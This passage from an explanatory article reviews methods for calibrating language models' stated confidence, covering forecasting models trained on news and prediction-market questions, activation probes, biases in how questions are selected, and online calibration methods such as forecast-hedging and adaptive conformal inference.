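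Part of the improvement may come from a general drop in confidence. In one example, the model had to name the next country to face a 25% US tariff. Its confidence fell from 85% to 60% and then to 30% during training, but it never gave the right answer, India. Low confidence suits news forecasting and SimpleQA, where small models are usually wrong, but not MMLU-Pro, where a smaller Qwen3 model answered 71% correctly in another study. The improvement on MMLU-Pro therefore suggests that OpenForecaster-8B did not simply apply the confidence level it had learned from forecasting.

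But the training did not carry over to a much more similar task. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three sets of 20,000 questions, using yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold and free-form questions from Forbes articles. The free-form score in the table is the average RLCR reward. Higher is better, and a model with zero confidence in every answer would score 0.

| Training questions | Free-form score | Yes-or-no questions from Metaculus |
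|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Starting level |
| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 | Improved |
| Half of each | 0.065 | Improved |
| Free-form only | 0.086 | No improvement |

Training only on free-form questions clearly helped with new free-form questions. The model was right 22.4% of the time and beat the 0.050 it would have scored by stating 22.4% confidence in every answer, so its confidence carried some information about which answers were right. The training did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 such questions from Metaculus when they trained OpenForecaster-8B.

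The Manifold questions differed in subject as well as format, and they went back five years. The outcomes of many of them may have been in the model's training data. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the idea that a model can learn a general skill of judging probabilities from any one kind of question.

The benefits also varied by subject. On the Guardian questions, accuracy rose by 11.6 percentage points for world news and 3.2 points for US news, but did not change for sport and fell by 1.1 points for football. Each group contains only 20 to 37 questions, so the differences are uncertain.

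### Missing evidence and misreported probabilities

A forecast can be wrong because the model missed an important article or because it drew the wrong probability from the articles it found. Ye and colleagues separate these errors in their work on ALPHABET, which trains a model to search for news as well as to forecast. They prove that the model's expected loss exceeds that of an ideal forecaster who uses all the available news by the sum of an information gap (the first error) and a reporting gap (the second).

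For example, suppose the articles a model has found support a probability of 60%. If it had read everything available, the right probability would have been 80% in half of such cases and 40% in the other half. The model states 90%. Using the squared error for a single event, the two gaps are

information gap = ½(0.8 − 0.6)² + ½(0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04

reporting gap = (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.09.

The total is 0.13, which equals the average squared difference between 90% and the ideal forecasts of 80% and 40%. If the model had stated 60%, it would have been calibrated in these cases despite missing some evidence. Better searching reduces the information gap, and calibration training targets the reporting gap.

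Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, most with several forecast dates. The model came out in July 2025 and the forecast dates began in August, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. The table shows results for March to May 2026 on later Polymarket events and on FutureX, a separate forecasting benchmark. The Brier scores use a scale from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Polymarket: accuracy | Polymarket: Brier score | FutureX: accuracy | FutureX: Brier score |
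|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Same, trained with OpenForecaster's method | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| Same, trained with ALPHABET | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026 | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found for the Polymarket questions. They then had both models forecast from each set of articles, and from the question alone.

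| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The articles the trained model found lowered the Brier score by about 0.015, while its better use of the same articles lowered it by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

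Without articles, the untrained model did worse than assigning equal probabilities would have (0.771), and the trained model did about as well as equal probabilities. Training removed some unjustified confidence, but the model's pretraining text gave it little advantage on these events.

The row for OpenForecaster's method provides another test of transfer, because that training used 52,183 free-form questions from newer articles and none from Polymarket. It improved the Brier score on FutureX but appeared to worsen it on Polymarket, although the confidence intervals there overlap. Ye and colleagues point out that the model also searched less after training, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4.

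The scoring may also have put the model at a disadvantage. The model gave a probability only for its top answer, and Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other options. If it gave one of five options 40%, each of the others got 15%, even if the model would have given one of them a much higher probability than the rest.

### A model that learned when to stop searching

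*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model to gather its own evidence. The model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions with the Brier score as the reward. It could search the web, read pages and request financial data. To prevent leaks, the system blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the forecast date and had a Claude Haiku model check the rest.

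The trained model searched 2.25 times per forecast instead of 3.8, and its calibration error fell by 30% to 40% in every setting.

| Setting | ECE before training | ECE after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, market price hidden | 0.185 | 0.128 | 31% |
| Market price visible | 0.099 | 0.065 | 34% |
| No search, market price hidden | 0.170 | 0.103 | 39% |

The reduction was at least as large without search, so better research can't be the main cause. The figures are imprecise because the test set has only 265 questions. With about 26 forecasts in each of ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have a measured ECE of around 0.07 by chance. In the first setting, the untrained model submitted forecasts for only 79% of the questions and the trained model for nearly all, so their ECEs are calculated on different sets of questions.

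Afifi and colleagues report that their trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, both from 2026. Its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. Anthropic and Google had stronger models by the time they published in October 2026.

Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.250, slightly better than either model, and the market's prices scored 0.189. The trained model became better calibrated than the commercial models, but across the test set its forecasts were no more useful than always forecasting 50%.

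### What forecasters' internal states reveal

A forecasting model's stated probability may not reflect all the information in its internal activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained on OpenForesight by reinforcement learning. The model was overconfident. Its confidence averaged near 50%, but it was right about 37% of the time. When it stated a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time.

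Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether each forecast would turn out right. On test questions, the probe's probabilities were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. The two were about equally good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 0.76.

This weakens the idea that the model's internal states held much more information about its accuracy than its stated confidences did. The probe was trained on thousands of forecasts marked right or wrong, and using the same results to correct the stated confidences might have worked equally well. Sarfati and colleagues made a similar comparison on mathematics, using a model trained with DCPO, a method that rewards reasoning and confidence separately. Corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against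 0.143), although the probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The probe's calibration also depended on the source of the questions.

| Source of questions | ECE: stated confidence | ECE: probe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test set | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 and early 2026 | 0.178 | 0.140 |

On the Al Jazeera questions, the probe's error was more than three times its error on the original test set. The AUROC of the stated confidence fell to 0.587, close to chance. So a change of news outlet and period worsened both measures, even though the task and format stayed the same.

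Reasoning had little effect on the stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family answer without writing any reasoning. Its confidence on each question was nearly the same as with reasoning (the rank correlation was 0.90), and on 67% of questions it gave the answer it most often reached with reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by just 1.9 percentage points.

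The written reasoning also did not always show what had influenced a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the smaller model's prompt. Of the removals that changed the stated probability by more than 5 points, 23% left the reasoning essentially unchanged. Even in these cases, the probe's output tended to change with the forecast, so the probe could help a developer find influences that the reasoning omits.

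### Which events become questions

People and programs choose the questions in these experiments, although the outcomes are real events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that prediction markets favour the subjects that interest their users. All the major sites over-represent US politics. Polymarket also has many questions on cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus on technology, Kalshi on sport, and Manifold on its users' personal lives. In the training set of Afifi and colleagues, 40% of the questions were about politics and 34% were about cryptocurrency or finance.

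*Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the OpenForecaster paper, presents news articles as a way to avoid this skew. News articles cover more subjects, but only events that journalists chose to report. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and Paleka and colleagues warn that news-based questions can miss important developments.

A skewed mixture of subjects doesn't necessarily harm calibration if the model can recognize each subject and has enough examples of it. News-based questions have a more serious problem, because the outcome can affect whether a question gets written. The question about Ukraine's prime minister came from an article reporting the appointment. If parliament had postponed the vote, there would have been no such article and probably no question. A model trained on these questions could learn that planned events nearly always go ahead. This might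 be one reason free-form training did not help with yes-or-no questions, where the event often doesn't happen.

Filters meant to remove easy questions can have a similar effect. ALPHABET's training events come from a collection described in *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which excludes events if the market had been nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. Suppose the market gives 1,000 events a 98% chance and 980 of them happen. Applied strictly, this rule would discard those 980 and keep the other 20, so in the remaining data, events given a 98% chance would never happen.

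Afifi and colleagues selected questions without looking at the outcome, keeping those whose market price was between 10% and 90% on the forecast date. But they hid this price from the model, and selecting on a variable the model isn't given can distort the probabilities it learns. Suppose the public evidence on a question usually supports a probability of 95%. The question enters the sample only if traders priced it at 90% or lower, perhaps because they knew something more, so fewer than 95% of such events in the sample are likely to happen. A model trained on this sample would learn to be too cautious on unfiltered questions. The test questions passed through the same filter, so the measured ECE would not reveal the error.

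## Calibration from outcomes observed during use

A forecaster can also learn from the target population by stating a probability, observing the outcome, adjusting and repeating. This requires no representative sample in advance, because the outcomes used to correct the forecasts come from the target population. The forecaster can also adapt to changes that would make a correction fitted before release out of date. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of events, even one that an opponent chooses to make the forecasts look bad. However, the forecaster must choose its forecasts partly at random, and they may be calibrated without being informative.

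### Why a predictable forecaster can always fail

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, who starts with a probability for every possible sequence of events and updates by Bayes' rule, expects to be well calibrated. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) showed that, whatever the starting probabilities, this expectation is wrong for some sequences. In his construction, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast x and never equals it. The chance is x + 0.5 if x is at most 0.5, and 1 − x otherwise. For example, a forecast of 0.3 comes with a true chance of 0.8, and a forecast of 0.8 with one of 0.2.

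Dawid replied with a different proof of the same conclusion, as V'yugin (2008) notes in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*. The simplest sequence that defeats a deterministic forecaster is

y_t = 1 if p_t < 0.5, and y_t = 0 otherwise,

where p_t is the forecast on day t and 1 means rain. For example, suppose a forecaster adds 1 to the number of rainy days so far and divides by the number of days so far plus 2.

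| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose it rains after every forecast below 0.5 and never after the others. Then every forecast is at least 0.5 away from the frequency of rain on days with that forecast. Every method that computes a single forecast from the past fails on some sequence like this one.

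Some events, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers elsewhere. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* also proves that any given forecaster is miscalibrated on sequences that are typical in a topological sense, although a Bayesian forecaster gives those sequences a total probability of zero.

### How randomizing restores calibration

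In Foster and Vohra's setting, the opponent may know the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far, but must choose each outcome before seeing the forecast, which the forecaster draws at random. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that the forecaster can be approximately calibrated under these rules. If the opponent had to announce its strategy first, the forecaster could calculate the probability of each outcome, round it to one of a fixed set of values and be approximately calibrated. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the forecaster then has a randomized strategy that does equally well without the announcement.

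That proof doesn't provide a practical method. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple one. Suppose the allowed forecasts are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each day, the forecaster takes these steps:

1. For each allowed forecast, take the frequency of rain on past days with that forecast and subtract the forecast. This is its error so far, which counts as zero if the forecast is unused.
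2. If any forecast has an error of zero, state that forecast.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where rain has been too frequent after the lower one and too rare after the higher one.
4. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make their average error zero.
5. Record the outcome.

Step 3 always succeeds when it is needed. It can't rain less often than a forecast of 0 predicts or more often than a forecast of 1 predicts, so the error must change sign somewhere between the two.

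For example, suppose it has rained on 48% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and 46% of the days with a forecast of 0.5. The errors are +0.08 and −0.04, so the forecaster states 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. Let a be 1 if it rains today and 0 if it doesn't. Today's error is a minus the forecast, and it makes the record worse if it has the same sign as the past error. The average product of the two errors is

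(1/3)(0.08)(a − 0.4) + (2/3)(−0.04)(a − 0.5) = 0.0027.

The outcome a cancels out, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing rain or sunshine. The small remainder comes from the distance between the two forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that the expected calibration error falls in the long run to at most half the spacing between allowed forecasts, which is 0.05 here. They call the method "backcasting" because it repairs the past record without predicting the weather.

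Convergence can be slow. Foster and Vohra's original bound on the total error over T forecasts grows as T^(2/3), according to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026). The bound on the average error therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many forecasts.

The randomized method also fails if the opponent sees the drawn forecast before choosing the outcome, and in practice people usually see a forecast before the event. Foster and Hart therefore propose continuous calibration, which pools nearby forecasts when measuring errors. In the table of rainy days, the forecasts on wet days approach 0.5, so pooling would eventually combine them with the forecasts of 0.5 on dry days. The pooled forecasts average about 0.5, and it rains on half of those days. A deterministic forecaster can guarantee this weaker kind of calibration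 even if everyone sees its forecasts in advance.

*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) instead lets the forecaster state a narrow interval, such as a 25% to 35% chance of rain. The forecast counts as 35% if it rains and 25% if it doesn't. With ten allowed values, this deterministic method keeps the calibration error after T forecasts below 0.05 + 10/T, or 0.06 after 1,000 forecasts.

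### Calibrated forecasts that miss the pattern

These guarantees require no knowledge of the weather. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0.5 is calibrated but misses a pattern that would allow perfect forecasts.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) use this example to argue for judging expertise by the Brier score, which is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast. The refinement part is the average variance of the outcomes among days with the same forecast.

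| Forecasts on dry and rainy days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The third forecaster is miscalibrated but much more useful than the second, because anyone who noticed the pattern in its errors could turn its forecasts into perfect ones.

A stricter test would check calibration separately on odd and even days, much as multicalibration checks it in separate groups. The constant forecast would fail this test on 0, 1, 0, 1, but pass it on 0, 0, 1, 1, where half of the odd days and half of the even days are rainy. Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey describes a theorem that a randomizing forecaster can satisfy any countable list of such checks at once. The theorem guarantees only that the forecasts will eventually agree with past outcomes, which is weaker than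 agreement with future ones.

Calibration still helps people who act on the forecasts. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that it is equivalent to having no regret in the long run, for any user whose gains and losses are bounded. With calibrated forecasts, someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast makes it worthwhile could not have done noticeably better by changing their response to every forecast of, say, 70%.

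### Correcting an existing model

A developer who already has an informative model can keep its ranking of cases and correct only its probabilities. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the model gave that same forecast. If events the model forecast at 70% have happened 40% of the time so far, its next 70% forecast becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the part due to miscalibration, whatever the sequence of events.

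The rule reacts slowly to sudden changes because it gives old and new outcomes equal weight. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 2,000 answers, and is right on 90% of the first 1,000 but only 60% of the next 1,000. The corrected confidence is then 75%, well above the model's recent accuracy. This lag doesn't violate the guarantee, because the guarantee compares the rule with the best single replacement for the whole period, which is also 75%.

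Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keeps reacting at the same speed. It applies to models that give a set of possible answers, such as a range of prices, meant to contain the true answer with a chosen frequency. Let α be the share of misses the developer will accept, for example 10%. At step t, the method makes the range just wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α_t of recent cases. It then updates α_t by the rule

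α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the range missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it. Gibbs and Candès set the step size γ to 0.005. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which pushes the miss rate toward one in ten.

Suppose conditions change so that the range misses twice as often as α_t implies. On average, the rule then closes 1% of the remaining gap at each step.

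| Steps after the change | α_t | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 20% |
| 69 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 230 | 0.055 | 11% |
| Long run | 0.050 | 10% |

Gibbs and Candès also prove a bound that holds for any data. When α_t starts at 0.1, the share of misses over T steps differs from 10% by at most 0.905 / (0.005T), or 181/T. This limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000.

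They tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, refitting the forecasting model on roughly the last five years of data. The method kept coverage near 90% throughout for all 12. Refitting alone was not enough for four of the stocks, where a version with a fixed α_t clearly failed at times to keep that coverage, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

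*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that, under arbitrary shifts, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over the whole stream of cases. If a fifth of the cases were hard, a method could reach 90% coverage by covering every easy case and only half of the hard ones. It could even reach 90% by giving a range that includes every possible value nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time.

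Language models can use feedback on their confidence without changes to their parameters. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which they stated their confidence and were scored with a strictly proper scoring rule. They then added a summary of each model's record, including any tendency to be over- or underconfident, to its prompt for new questions. Across four models and three benchmarks, this reduced average ECE by 58% and improved accuracy. The summary comes from a completed game, so a developer would have to keep updating it with new outcomes as the population changed.

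### What the feedback must be like

In the game that Gupta and Ramdas describe, the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. In practice, outcomes often arrive later, and the forecaster repeats its errors until they do. In the example where the miss rate doubled, a delay of 1,000 cases would lead to about 100 extra misses before the method began to adjust. For a forecast of five-year survival, the patients and treatments may have changed by the time the first outcome is known.

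The outcomes must also come from the target population. A model that serves two hospitals but receives outcomes from only one will become calibrated at that hospital, and its forecasts at the other may improve or get worse.

Feedback should also cover questions the model declines to answer. Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is at least 0.5, and it assigns 0.4 confidence to its answers on a kind of question it would get right 80% of the time. It will never answer those questions, so no outcome will correct the 0.4. A developer can avoid this by checking the model's answers on a small random sample of the questions it would have declined.

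Users can also bias the feedback by choosing which answers to report. If they report half of the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 64% of the time. Selection on outcomes distorts a training sample in the same way.

A user's opinion is not an outcome either. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) found that users' responses, such as attempts at persuasion, can worsen a language model's calibration as a conversation goes on. A model that lowers its confidence whenever someone objects is learning how often people object, which may have little to do with how often it is wrong.

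### Reinforcement learning before and after release

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of questions also adjusts confidence to observed results, but the adjustment stops when training ends. The same is true of forecasting models trained on past events. If a model's answers at 0.9 confidence are right only 60% of the time in a new domain, it will keep stating 0.9. An online correction would usually need about 100 outcomes at that confidence level to estimate the model's accuracy there to within 10 percentage points.

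This kind of online correction cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that share the same stated confidence. Separate running corrections could remove most of the underconfidence on everyday reasoning and the overconfidence on obscure facts in the RLCR model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA. They would do little to improve its weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on obscure facts, because that would require better signals about individual answers. Reinforcement learning can help a model find such signals before release, and outcomes during use can then be used to correct the probabilities it attaches to them.

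Continued training on live outcomes could in principle do both. The developer would apply the same calibration reward to users' questions and update the model's parameters as the answers become known. This would need far more feedback than correcting a few confidence levels, since Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions to train their model. The guarantees described here also wouldn't apply, because they cover specific update rules and not a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. An update that improves confidence on this month's questions could worsen it on others, so the developer would still need to compare the model's stated confidence with new outcomes after each update.
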